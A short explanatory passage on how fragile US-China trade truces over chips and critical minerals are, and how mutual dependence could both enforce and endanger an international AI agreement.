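Even trade agreements between the United States and China are short-lived. In November, China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire, and the wider trade truce had a deadline in January, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China's commerce ministry was also threatening countermeasures against the new chip rules. Because the two countries depend on each other for chips and minerals, each can punish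 the other for cheating on an AI agreement. But a quarrel over minerals could also end an agreement that both had kept.
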